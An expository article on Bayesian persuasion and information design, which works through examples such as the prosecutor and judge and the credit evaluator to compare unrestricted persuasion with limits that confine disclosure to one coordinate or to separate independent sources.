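# Disclosing one dimension of a multidimensional state: constrained information design compared with unconstrained persuasion

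## What is information design, and what can a one-dimension limit mean?

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how one party should release information to influence what another does. The principal, whom much of the literature calls the sender, decides in advance what the other party, the receiver, will get to learn. He takes that choice into account and then acts in his own interest. She does not pay him or change his options. For example, Kamenica's (2019) review of the field, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that a school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and that Google can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic.

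Introductory examples usually have a single unknown, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a student is able. Most things worth disclosing have several. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) mentions a credit evaluation that covers both an applicant's liquidity and collateral. Suppose the evaluator may report on only one dimension. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on exactly what the rule forbids, which the phrase "only one dimension" doesn't specify.

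### State, experiment and commitment

The state is the collection of unknown facts that affect payoffs. In the credit case it is a vector (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is liquidity and x₂ is collateral. The principal and receiver share a prior μ₀, a probability distribution over states. An experiment is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability π(s | ω) of each message s in each state ω. A blood test and a school's grading policy are both experiments. Silence is also an experiment, one that sends the same message in every state.

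The principal picks an experiment, and the receiver sees which one she picked. Chance then draws the state from the prior and the message from the experiment. The receiver sees the message and forms a posterior, his updated belief, by Bayes' rule:

μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

He then takes his best action under that belief. The usual convention is that he breaks ties in the principal's favor, which ensures that a best experiment exists.

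Commitment means that the principal cannot change the rule, or hide or falsify the message, once she knows the result. This is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow argue in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which launched the modern literature, that it is weaker than it looks. For example, medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and schools publish their grading policies. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the equilibrium outcomes stay the same even if the principal can conceal results, provided that any message she does send is verifiable. They also show that a principal with commitment gains at least as much as she would in any other communication game with the same payoffs, including "cheap talk", where she can say anything without penalty. Her payoff with commitment is therefore an upper limit on what she can gain without it.

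### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a prosecutor (the principal) and a judge (the receiver). Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so he convicts when his belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. She chooses which forensic tests and witnesses the investigation will use, and the law requires her to report the results.

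If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and he always acquits. If it reveals everything, he convicts exactly the guilty defendants, so the conviction rate is 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation has two outcomes, g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g, while an innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. Outcome g then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these cases involve guilty defendants, so after g the judge's belief is exactly 0.5 and he convicts. The conviction rate is 0.6, even though everyone knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

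Nobody has deceived the judge, because he knows how the prosecutor built the investigation, and guilt really is as likely as innocence whenever the message is g. The prosecutor is pooling, which means she sends the same message in different states, in proportions that leave the judge just willing to convict. If g raised his belief in guilt above 0.5, she could send g for a few more innocent defendants and win more convictions.

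The gain from an experiment is the principal's expected payoff minus her payoff from revealing nothing, which is 0 here. The gain is therefore 0.6 from the best investigation and 0.3 from full disclosure. The judge gains nothing from the best investigation. His verdict is right with probability 0.7, which is the 0.4 probability that the investigation ends in i plus the 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and it ends in g. He would be right equally often if he acquitted everyone.

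### Beliefs must average to the prior

The posteriors in this example are 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so their average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the prior. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors from any experiment to average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible", and they prove the converse, that every Bayes-plausible distribution comes from some experiment. To make posterior μₛ occur with probability τ(μₛ), the principal sends message s in state ω with probability μₛ(ω) τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω). For an innocent defendant and message g, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as above.

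The principal can therefore choose a distribution of beliefs directly instead of an experiment. Let v(μ) be her expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ. If an experiment induces two beliefs, one on either side of the prior, her payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the corresponding points on the graph of v. The most she can get, using any number of beliefs, is the value at the prior of the concave envelope of v, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards, so the envelope is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond it. At μ = 0.3 it equals 0.6. The principal does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if v is convex.

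Kamenica traces the technique to the 1960s, when Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The concern was that the United States' negotiating strategy might reveal facts about its arsenal.

One can also check an answer without searching through experiments. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2023), in *The Persuasion Duality*, assign each state a number, called its price, and require that the average under any belief μ be at least v(μ). Among all assignments that meet this requirement, the lowest average at the prior equals the principal's best payoff. In the prosecutor's case, assign 0 to "innocent" and 2 to "guilty". The average at belief μ is then 2μ, which is never below v(μ), and at the prior it is 0.6, so no investigation can yield more than 0.6.

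### When only the posterior mean matters

With two states, a belief is a single number and one can draw v on paper, but with a thousand states, a belief has 999 free numbers. Much of the literature avoids this problem by assuming that payoffs depend on the receiver's belief only through the posterior mean, his expected value of the state after he sees the message. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, interpret this assumption as risk neutrality, meaning that for each action, both sides' payoffs are linear in the state.

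The concave envelope of the principal's payoff as a function of the posterior mean can overstate what the principal can achieve. In a counterexample from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the state is −1, 0 or 1 and the principal's payoff is the square of the posterior mean. The envelope equals 1 everywhere, but a payoff of 1 would require the receiver to be certain of −1 or of 1 after every message. That is impossible if each state has probability 1/3, because the state is 0 a third of the time. The payoff is convex, so full disclosure is best, and it yields only 2/3.

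The right description of what she can achieve uses mean-preserving contractions. Take the distribution of the state, gather up some of its probability and move it to its own average; then do the same elsewhere if you like. The result has the same mean and less spread. Formally, a distribution F is a mean-preserving contraction of G if the expectation of ψ under F is no greater than under G for every convex function ψ. For a state between 0 and 1 there is an equivalent test on the cumulative distribution functions, which Curello and Sinander state as

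∫₀ˣ F ≤ ∫₀ˣ G for every x in [0, 1], with equality at x = 1.

A distribution F of posterior means can arise from some experiment if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The condition is necessary because, by Jensen's inequality, any convex function ψ evaluated at the posterior mean is at most the posterior average of ψ, and averaging over messages gives the condition. Conversely, if F is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, a theorem of Strassen gives a joint distribution of a number m and the state in which m has distribution F, the state has its prior distribution, and the expected state given m is m. The principal observes the state, draws m from its conditional distribution given that state, and announces it, so the receiver's posterior mean is m.

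If the state is uniform on [0, 1], the right-hand side of the test is x²/2. A message that tells the receiver only whether the state is above 1/2 induces means of 1/4 and 3/4, each with probability 1/2. The left-hand side then equals x²/2 at x = 1/2 and is below it at every other x strictly between 0 and 1, so this distribution passes the test. Means of 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, also average to 1/2, but no experiment can produce them because the left-hand side at x = 1/2 would be 1/4, above the limit of 1/8.

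Now suppose the receiver acts only if his posterior mean is at least 0.75, and the principal wants him to act. Full disclosure succeeds with probability 0.25. Pooling all states above 0.5 produces a mean of exactly 0.75 and succeeds with probability 0.5. This is the prosecutor's strategy applied to a continuum of states. Jia and colleagues give the general rule for cutoffs, which is to pool the highest states and make the pool as large as possible while its average still reaches the cutoff. This is optimal because, among all events of a given probability, the one made up of the highest states has the highest average.

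With several coordinates, the posterior mean is a vector, and the convex-function definition still applies unchanged. However, Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, notes that the integral test has no direct analogue in higher dimensions. A principal who pools on a line pools over intervals, but in a plane she may pool over regions or along segments, and there can be uncountably many separate segments.

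### One number can carry two

Suppose a regulator tries to confine the credit evaluator to one dimension by requiring her message to be a single number. She can still reveal everything. If liquidity is 0.3725… and collateral is 0.8149…, she can alternate their digits and announce 0.38712459…. The receiver then reads liquidity from the odd decimal places and collateral from the even ones. (Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, so the two sides agree beforehand which to use.) The same method can pack two hundred coordinates into one number. It can also relabel the messages of any experiment as single numbers. Because beliefs depend on the messages' probabilities and not their names, the requirement doesn't restrict what the evaluator can disclose.

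Nisan and Segal (2006), who study how much people must communicate to allocate goods efficiently, call codes of this sort "dimension smuggling." Earlier work ruled them out by requiring communication to be continuous. This excludes the digit code, because any continuous code from a square to a line sends two states to the same number. The reason is that removing an interior point disconnects a line segment but leaves a square connected. But the requirement also excludes useful protocols, such as announcing which of several discrete allocations to adopt. Nisan and Segal instead define the distance between two messages as the distance between the sets of states that lead to them. Under this definition, the interleaved numbers form a two-dimensional set, because each corresponds to a single point of the square.

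In persuasion the principal rarely needs to pack extra dimensions into her message. Kamenica notes that in the basic model she never needs more messages than there are actions. If a loan officer can only approve or reject, the evaluator can achieve her unrestricted best with two messages, "approve" and "reject", whether the applicant has two relevant features or fifty. The recommendation has no dimension, yet it may depend on every coordinate of the state. A limit on how the message may depend on the state does constrain her.

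### The limits worth telling apart

Under unrestricted persuasion the principal may use any experiment on the whole state. The table lists five ways to restrict her.

| Limit | What the principal may do | In the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate limit | Let the message depend on one coordinate, fixed before she sees the state | Report on liquidity only |
| Coordinate picked after seeing the state | Report on one coordinate, using the whole state to pick which | Report whichever of the two is stronger |
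| Index limit | Let the message depend on one weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights she chooses | Report on 0.6 × liquidity + 0.4 × collateral |
| Fixed menu | Choose from a list of experiments given from outside | Commission one of the approved audits |
| Limited attention or channel capacity | Use the whole state, but convey only so much about it | Issue a grade on a three-step scale |

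The coordinate limit is the easiest to analyse. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that one can always redefine the state as the result of the most informative test available to the evaluator. If she can test only liquidity, then liquidity is the state, and collateral enters through its expected effect on payoffs given liquidity. The concave envelope and the contraction result apply to this smaller problem. For example, if the two coordinates are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the officer approves when their expected sum is at least 1.25, a report on liquidity leaves expected collateral at 0.5, so expected liquidity must reach 0.75. This is the cutoff problem above, and the evaluator wins approval with probability 0.5.

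It matters whether the dimensions are independent, because communication on one dimension often reveals information on others. Levy and Razin (2007) stress this in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, and it also holds when the sender can commit to a disclosure rule. For example, if collateral always moves one for one with liquidity, limiting disclosure to liquidity restricts nothing.

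Letting the evaluator pick the coordinate after seeing the state relaxes the limit, and her choice then also conveys information. Suppose she always reports the larger of two independent uniform coordinates. From the message "liquidity is 0.8", the officer also learns that collateral is below 0.8, so he lowers its expected value from 0.5 to 0.4. If she commits to her picking rule, she can do at least as well as under a coordinate limit, because "always report liquidity" is one of the rules she could choose.

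An index limit likewise includes the coordinate limit as a special case, with weights 1 and 0. When the coordinates take only finitely many values, however, a single index can reveal all of them. For example, if liquidity and collateral are whole-number scores from 0 to 9, an index with weights 10 and 1 is a two-digit number whose digits are the two scores. This can't happen with continuously distributed coordinates, because each value of a weighted sum is consistent with a whole line of states. An index limit therefore restricts disclosure little in a discrete example unless the rule also constrains the weights.

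The last two rows of the table do not single out a dimension. A menu may contain tests of one coordinate or of all of them, and *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) studies a principal who can run several permitted experiments in turn. Limits on attention or capacity restrict the quantity of information. *No Extra Signals Needed* (2026) also distinguishes restricting the structure of a disclosure rule from bounding the number of messages. Some quantity limits are extra conditions on the average over posteriors, beyond the requirement that posteriors average to the prior. Doval and Skreta (2018) give general tools for such problems in *Constrained Information Design*.

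### Why a limit cannot help a committed principal

Each of these limits leaves the principal with a subset of her original experiments. The best choice from a subset cannot beat the best choice from the full set, so no limit on her experiments can raise her payoff as long as she commits and the receiver otherwise behaves as before.

The subset argument needs both provisos. Without commitment, a prosecutor who could report anything would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore her and she would win no convictions. A rule that forced her to reveal the truth would raise her conviction rate from 0 to 0.3, still below the 0.6 she could reach with commitment. The argument also fails if the limit changes how the receiver behaves, as when a loan officer discards a long report but reads a single score.

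The argument also does not extend to the receiver, who may benefit when the sender is restricted. If the prosecutor must choose between silence and full disclosure, she chooses full disclosure. Her payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the judge's rises from 0.7 to 1. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, find a similar conflict in advertising, where more messages let the advertiser target better but customers may prefer less targeting.

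A limit does not lower the principal's payoff if one of her best unrestricted experiments already satisfies it. She may well discard dimensions even without a limit. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) finds that when the state is continuous and has many coordinates, an unrestricted principal does best to project it onto a lower-dimensional object. (A strictly convex payoff must be an exception, because it calls for full disclosure.) That object is generally curved, and its shape depends on her preferences, so it need not match any single coordinate or weighted sum of coordinates.

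## What does it cost to report on one coordinate instead of the whole state?

Reporting on one coordinate instead of the whole state can lose the principal nothing or nearly all of the gain from persuasion, depending on the prior and on how the receiver decides. An example from Jia and colleagues shows how the loss arises. Two independent coordinates, X₁ and X₂, each take the value 1 or −2 with equal probability. The receiver acts if his expected value of X₁ + X₂ is at least 0, and the principal wants him to act. The states (1, 1), (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (−2, −2) are equally likely and have sums 2, −1, −1 and −4, so a fully informed receiver would act only in the first.

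### Five ways to disclose two coordinates

If the principal reveals nothing, the receiver expects −1/2 from each coordinate and −1 in total, so he never acts. The gain from any other rule therefore equals the probability that he acts.

If she reveals both coordinates, he acts only in state (1, 1), which has probability 1/4.

If she reveals X₂ and says nothing about X₁, he still expects X₁ to be −1/2. When X₂ = 1, he expects the sum to be 1/2 and acts. When X₂ = −2, he expects it to be −5/2 and does not act. He acts with probability 1/2, twice as often as under full disclosure.

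Revealing only X₂ works better here than revealing the whole state. The receiver acts if the expected sum is at least 0. If he learns only that X₂ = 1, the state could be (1, 1) or (−2, 1). The sum of 2 in the first state more than offsets the sum of −1 in the second, so the average is 1/2 and he acts in both. If he also learned X₁, he would still act in (1, 1) but would refuse in (−2, 1). Learning X₁ would not persuade him to act when X₂ = −2, because the sum is then negative whatever X₁ is.

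The pool's average is 1/2 and the receiver needs only 0, so the principal can also send the good message for some draws of X₂ = −2. Since X₁ contributes −1/2, the expected value of X₂ given the message must be at least 1/2. If she pools all of X₂ = 1 (probability 1/2) with draws of X₂ = −2 that have total probability m, that expected value is (1/2 − 2m) / (1/2 + m), which equals 1/2 when m = 1/10. The receiver then acts with probability 3/5. No report on X₂ alone does better, because the concave envelope runs in a straight line from 0 at a posterior mean of −2 to 1 at a posterior mean of 1/2, and its height at the prior mean of −1/2 is 1.5/2.5 = 3/5.

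A principal who may use the whole state pools (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1) and reveals (−2, −2). The average sum in the pool is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so the receiver acts whenever the state is in the pool, which happens with probability 3/4. The principal can't do better, because the pool already contains every other state and adding any of (−2, −2) would bring the average below 0.

The table compares the pool she forms from X₂ alone with the pool she forms from both coordinates.

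| State (X₁, X₂) | Sum | Probability in the pool on X₂ alone | Probability in the joint pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | 1/20 | 1/4 |
| (−2, −2) | −4 | 1/20 | 0 |
| Total | | 3/5 | 3/4 |

State (1, 1) adds 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 to the pool's total, and the other states in the pool can together subtract at most that much. Including (−2, 1) subtracts 1/4 for both principals, which leaves 1/4. The unrestricted principal uses this to include all of (1, −2), where each unit of probability subtracts 1. The principal who sees only X₂ cannot tell (1, −2) from (−2, −2), where each unit subtracts 4, so she must include the two in equal proportion. Each unit of probability she adds then subtracts 2.5 on average, so she can add only 1/10.

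This is the trade-off the coordinate limit rules out. She can't accept a low value of one coordinate on the condition that the other is high. In this example the limit costs her 0.15, or a fifth of what she could get. (She would do better if she could pick the coordinate after seeing the state.)

### Separate sources that each report on their own coordinate

Jia and colleagues' general model is less restrictive than a limit to one coordinate. A separate source observes each of n independent coordinates. For instance, a buyer may want a system whose total weight or power draw stays under a limit, while each supplier can test only its own component. The principal, here the system's vendor, fixes every supplier's grading rule in advance. The receiver, here the buyer, sees all the reports and cares about the sum of the coordinates. The sources have no interests of their own and follow their rules,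 using independent private randomness where a rule requires it.

If all sources but one stay silent, the principal reports on only one coordinate. Her best payoff with separate sources therefore lies between her payoff from the best single-coordinate report and the joint value, her best payoff from unrestricted persuasion.

Because the coordinates and the reports are independent across sources, the receiver's posterior mean of the sum is the sum of the posterior means:

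E[X₁ + … + Xₙ | all reports] = E[X₁ | report 1] + … + E[Xₙ | report n].

Each source loses nothing by announcing only its own posterior mean, and the receiver adds these means up. Jia and colleagues describe the difference from the unrestricted case as one of order. An unrestricted principal first sums the coordinates and can then induce any mean-preserving contraction of the sum, as *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows. Separate sources each contract their own coordinate first, so the total is a sum of independent contractions. The unrestricted principal can induce every distribution that separate sources can, but in the example only she can induce a posterior mean of 0 with probability 3/4 and −4 otherwise.

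Using two sources can be worse for the sender than using one. In the obvious scheme, each source pools X = 1 with half of X = −2, so it reports 0 with probability 3/4. The receiver acts only if both reports are 0, which happens with probability 9/16. If the sender silences one source, she can get the receiver to act with probability 3/5.

Jia and colleagues state that 3/5 is the best that separate sources can do here, and we can check this by hand. If one source's rule is fixed, the principal controls only the distribution of the other source's posterior mean. A concave envelope needs at most two values of that mean, so each source needs only a low report and a high one. After we add 2 to every report, reports lie between 0 and 3, average 1.5, and must total 4. Two low reports total at most 3, so they never suffice.

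- Suppose the receiver acts only when both reports are high, at values a and b. These have probabilities of at most 1.5/a and 1.5/b. Since a and b are at least 1.5 and total at least 4, their product is at least 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, and he acts with probability at most 2.25/3.75 = 3/5.
- Suppose he acts exactly when one particular source reports high. That report must reach 4 together with a low report of at most 1.5, so it is at least 2.5, and its probability is at most 1.5/2.5 = 3/5.
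- Suppose a high report from either source is enough. Then each low report is at least 1 and each high report at least 2.5, so a source reports high with probability at most 1/3, and at least one does so with probability at most 5/9.

The order of reporting matters too. Let source 1 go first and report a posterior mean of 1/2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. After 1/2, source 2 stays silent, the expected sum is exactly 0, and the receiver acts. After −1, source 2 reveals X₂, and the receiver acts if it is 1. The receiver therefore acts with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is nearly halfway from 3/5 to 3/4. Source 2 still sees only its own coordinate, but it now knows how high the posterior mean of X₂ must be for the receiver to act. Jia and colleagues leave open how much of the joint value sequential reports recover in general.

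### How much separate reports can lose

In the general results, the receiver acts with probability g(y) when his posterior mean is y, where g is any nondecreasing function with values between 0 and 1. This covers a fixed cutoff, a cutoff the principal doesn't know exactly, and a population of receivers with different cutoffs. The symbol q denotes the joint value.

For a single cutoff, a simple lower bound comes from having each source pool the top part of its distribution, with total probability q equal to the joint value. When all n sources pool at once, the receiver acts, because each coordinate's average over its top q is at least its average within the best joint pool. This happens with probability qⁿ, which is 9/16 in the example. The bound is weak when there are many sources. With a joint value of 3/4 and twenty sources, it is only about 0.003.

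Jia and colleagues' main theorem gives a bound that does not depend on n. For independent coordinates with finite means and any nondecreasing g, separate reports achieve at least q²/144, or at least q²/36 when there is a single known cutoff. With a joint value of q = 3/4, the second bound is 1/64, far below the 3/5 in the example, so the constant has little practical use. The theorem does show that the loss is at worst quadratic, up to a constant, however many coordinates the state has.

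The proof for a cutoff t uses an idea called sparse pooling. When many sources pool at once, most of them usually fall outside their pools, and their disappointing reports lower the sum. The construction therefore typically has at most one source pool, while the rest reveal their coordinates exactly.

1. Look at the sum of all coordinates except coordinate i, and find a fairly good level for it, one that it reaches or exceeds with probability about q/3 (at least q/3, in the exact definition). The target for source i is the report that would bring the total up to t from that level.
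2. Source i's capacity is the largest probability it can pool, taking its highest values first, while keeping the pool's average at or above its target.
3. If the capacities add up to at least q/6, scale them down so that they add up to exactly q/6, and let each source pool that much.
4. If they add up to less than q/6, have every source reveal everything.

Suppose the capacities are large enough for pooling. When source i pools, the others' sum is good enough with probability at least q/3, and the probability that another source also pools is at most q/6. The receiver therefore acts with probability at least q/3 − q/6 = q/6 when source i pools. The sources' pooling probabilities add up to q/6, so summing over sources shows that the receiver acts with probability at least q²/36 overall.

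It is harder to show that full disclosure does well when the capacities are small. Let p be the probability that the sum reaches the cutoff t by itself, B the total capacity, and U the average amount by which the sum exceeds t (counting 0 when it falls short). Jia and colleagues cap every coordinate at its target and split U into the part that comes from single coordinates above their targets and the part that remains after capping. They bound the first by 3UB/(2q) and the second by 27Up/q². The two parts add up to at least U, so dividing by U gives B + 18p/q ≥ 2q/3. If B is below q/6, then p must exceed q²/36. So if no source has much to gain by pooling, the sum reaches the cutoff by itself often enough for full disclosure to do well.

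The result for cutoffs extends to a general g because a principal can always aim at one well-chosen cutoff. Doing so loses at most a further factor of 4, which raises the factor from 36 to 144.

### Two coordinates can already produce the quadratic loss

The exponent 2 can't be improved, even with two sources and a known cutoff. Jia and colleagues prove this with a family of examples. In one example, the cutoff is 1. Coordinate X₁ is 11 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0, and X₂ is 0.99 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.

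An unrestricted principal pools every state in which the sum is positive. These states have probability 0.10009, and the expected sum is 0.0011 + 0.099 = 0.1001, so the average in the pool is just above 1 and the receiver acts about a tenth of the time. When X₂ is positive, it is 0.01 below the threshold of 1, and pooling these states with the rare large values of X₁ makes up the difference.

Source 1 can't aim this way because it doesn't know whether X₂ is positive. Its best strategy is roughly to spread its jackpot over a random 11 percent of draws, giving each a report of 0.01. X₂ is positive in only a tenth of those draws, so the receiver acts with probability 0.011. Jia and colleagues' argument shows that no pair of separate rules can raise this probability above 0.0121. The joint value is 0.1, and its square is 0.01.

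A principal who may report on only one coordinate does much worse still. If she reports on X₂, the expected sum never exceeds 0.9911, so the receiver never acts. If she reports on X₁, she has to raise its expected value to 0.901 to make the receiver act, which she can do with probability 0.0011/0.901, or about 0.0012. The family of examples allows a rarer jackpot and a smaller shortfall, which push this probability towards 0 while the joint value stays at 0.1 or more. The quadratic guarantee therefore applies to separate reports on all the coordinates, and no guarantee of this kind holds under a coordinate limit, even with two independent coordinates and a plain sum.

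The loss can also be large when the joint value is close to 1. Suppose there are nine independent coordinates, each equal to 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0, and the receiver acts when the expected sum is at least 10. The prior expected sum is 9, so an unrestricted principal can pool states with an average sum of 10 and get the receiver to act with probability 0.9. If nine separate sources reveal everything, the receiver acts when at least one coordinate is positive, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. If only one source reports, the other eight coordinates contribute 8 in expectation, so the source must raise the expected value of its own coordinate to at least 2, which it can do half the time.

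No other separate scheme beats 0.61 here, which follows from a hard theorem in probability. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2006 that the sum of n independent nonnegative variables, each with mean 1, is below n + 1 with probability at least 1/e, or about 0.37, but he could prove it only with 1/13. *On Feige's conjecture* (Nie and Wei, 2026) proves the sharp bound, (n/(n+1))ⁿ, which is 0.387 for n = 9. *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves it independently. Both proofs came from work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. As n grows, the joint value in the example tends to 1, while separate reports never exceed 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. But the gap vanishes if the joint value is exactly 1, because the cutoff is then no higher than the prior mean and no disclosure is needed.

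If the joint value is q, the worst case for separate reports is between q²/36 and the smaller of q² and 0.63. Jia and colleagues do not determine its exact value.

### When the principal does not know the receiver's rule

All of this assumes that the principal knows g and fits the reports to it, but she may have to fix the reports before she knows who will read them. Jia and colleagues use only the prior to construct one set of rules that works for every nondecreasing g. For every ε > 0, it achieves at least a constant times q^(2+ε), where the constant depends only on ε.

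The construction mixes the sparse pooling schemes. Level j = 1, 2, 3, … targets the highest cutoff that an unrestricted principal could reach with probability 2⁻ʲ. Each source privately randomizes, revealing its coordinate with probability 1/2 and following the sparse pooling rule for level j with probability 1/(2j(j+1)). For any receiver cutoff, some level targets a cutoff at least as high, and an unrestricted principal could reach that target with at least half the probability of reaching the receiver's cutoff. The sources don't coordinate their draws, but they rarely interfere with one another because the expected number that pool, across all levels, is at most 1/24.

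The small extra loss in the exponent is unavoidable, because different cutoffs call for conflicting reports. If the cutoff equals the prior mean, silence always succeeds. A very high cutoff may require every source to send a very good report at once, but a source that sometimes sends very good reports must sometimes send reports below its prior mean, which makes the scheme do badly at the low cutoff. Jia and colleagues give examples with n + 1 coordinates and two cutoffs in which every scheme achieves less than ln(n+1)/n times the square of the joint value at one cutoff or the other. For n = 100 that factor is about 0.046. If the sources can draw the level jointly in public, the loss relative to q² shrinks to a factor of order 1/ln²(e/q).

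### Correlated coordinates and payoffs that are not sums

The guarantees for separate reports require independent coordinates. Consider three states: (0, 10) with probability 1/22, (9, −10) with probability 10/22 and (0, −10) with probability 1/2. The sums are 10, −1 and −10, and the cutoff is 0. An unrestricted principal pools the first two states, whose average sum is exactly 0, and the receiver acts with probability 1/2. Separate sources would need to keep (0, −10) out of that pool, but neither can, because source 1 observes 0 in both (0, −10) and (0, 10), and source 2 observes −10 in both (0, −10) and (9, −10). Jia and colleagues show that the receiver then acts with probability at most 3/22, or about 0.14. If 100 replaces 10, 99 replaces 9 and the probabilities are adjusted to match, the joint value is still 1/2 but the bound falls to about 0.015. So no function of the joint value can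 serve as a guarantee under arbitrary correlation.

The payoff must also be a sum, or close to one. Suppose n coordinates are fair coin tosses worth 0 or 1. The receiver's payoff is the number of ones, capped at n/2, plus a bonus of 8⁻ⁿ if every toss is a one. The receiver acts if the expected payoff reaches a cutoff slightly above n/2. An unrestricted principal can pool the upper half of the distribution, where the capped payoff is always n/2 and the bonus lifts the average above the cutoff, so the receiver acts with probability 1/2. Separate sources can't form a large pool that excludes every state below the cap, and including any such state lowers the average by far more than the bonus raises it. Jia and colleagues show that with separate sources the receiver acts with probability at most e^(−n/128), which is about 0.0004 for a thousand coordinates. The example is contrived, but its payoff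 is fairly well behaved, since it rises with every coordinate, treats them all alike, and is the maximum of several weighted sums.

For some payoffs that are not sums, separate reports lose much less. *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms* (Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper, 2025) studies a customer who may join one of K service locations, such as vaccination centers, or none. Each location reports on its own state, and the goal is for the customer to join any of them. The paper shows that if the locations are independent, separate reports achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of the joint value. This bound is 3/4 for two locations and falls toward 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, as K grows. No constant larger than 1 − 1/e holds for every such system. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) had already shown that signaling separately about each of several identical, independent options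 achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best payoff.

The two coordinates from the start of the section show why it is easier to persuade a receiver who chooses between options than one who adds them up. Let X₁ and X₂ now be the values of two options, of which the receiver may take one. He takes an option if its expected value is at least 0, so each source by itself can persuade him with probability 3/4. The optimal rule here is for each source to do what it would do alone. The receiver refuses only if both reports are bad, so he acts with probability 1 − 1/16 = 15/16, compared with a joint value of 1. After one bad report he can still take the other option. When he adds the coordinates, every bad report lowers the total, which is why the same two coordinates gave only 3/5, compared with a joint value of 3/4.

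Correlation weakens the guarantee here too. Without independence, Mirzavand Boroujeni and colleagues can guarantee only 1/K of the joint value for K locations. For ten locations, the guarantee drops from about 65 percent to 10 percent, and their counterexample shows that no guarantee could exceed 26 percent.

### When separate reports cost nothing

Losses come from decision rules, such as cutoffs, that are neither concave nor convex. As with a single unknown, an unrestricted principal reveals nothing if g is concave over the whole range of possible sums, and everything if it is convex. Separate sources achieve the joint value exactly in both cases, by all staying silent in the first and each revealing its own coordinate in the second.

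The coordinate limit also doesn't lower the principal's payoff when g is concave, but it does when g is convex, because the principal would then like to reveal everything and may reveal only one coordinate. Suppose there are the original two coordinates, with sums between −4 and 2, and the receiver acts with probability (y + 4)²/36. The principal's expected payoff is 0.25 from revealing nothing, 0.3125 from revealing one coordinate, and 0.375 from revealing both, so the limit halves the gain from 0.125 to 0.0625. This is because the gain from a squared payoff is proportional to the variance of the posterior mean, and one of two identical independent coordinates has half the variance of the sum. With two hundred such coordinates and a payoff of the same form, revealing one would give 1/200 of the gain from revealing them all.

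## Does it matter whether the dimension is picked before or after the state is seen?

A principal who may show only one coordinate can do much better if she picks it after seeing the state. In the earlier two-coordinate example, each coordinate is 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the receiver acts if he expects the sum to be at least 0. The best report on a coordinate fixed in advance persuades him with probability 3/5. If the principal sees both coordinates before choosing which one to show him, she can persuade him with probability 3/4, the most she could achieve without any restriction.

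### Showing a 1 whenever there is one

Suppose the sender shows a coordinate equal to 1 whenever there is one, and tosses a fair coin to choose if both are. The receiver sees "X₁ = 1" whenever the state is (1, −2), which has probability 1/4, and half the time when it is (1, 1), which adds probability 1/8. He therefore puts probability 2/3 on (1, −2), where the sum is −1, and 1/3 on (1, 1), where it is 2. The expected sum is 0, so he acts. By symmetry, he also acts when he sees "X₂ = 1". He sees a −2 only in state (−2, −2), and then he refuses, so he acts with probability 3/4.

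The receiver also learns from her choice of coordinate. Seeing "X₁ = 1" lowers the receiver's estimate of X₂ from −1/2 to −1, because she always shows X₁ = 1 when X₂ is −2 but only half the time when X₂ is 1. The rule also restores the trade-off between coordinates that a coordinate limit prevents.

The coin has to be fair. If she always showed X₁ in state (1, 1), "X₂ = 1" could come only from (−2, 1), where the sum is −1. The receiver would not act after that message, and the probability that he acts would drop to 1/2. Any other bias also makes the expected sum negative for one of the two messages.

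The sender doesn't need to commit to this rule if the receiver can verify the coordinate she shows. In (1, −2) and (−2, 1), only showing the 1 persuades him, so she has no reason to switch. In (1, 1) either coordinate persuades him, so she is willing to toss the coin. In (−2, −2) she has no 1 to show. If he couldn't verify the coordinate, she would claim a 1 in that state too, and he would ignore her.

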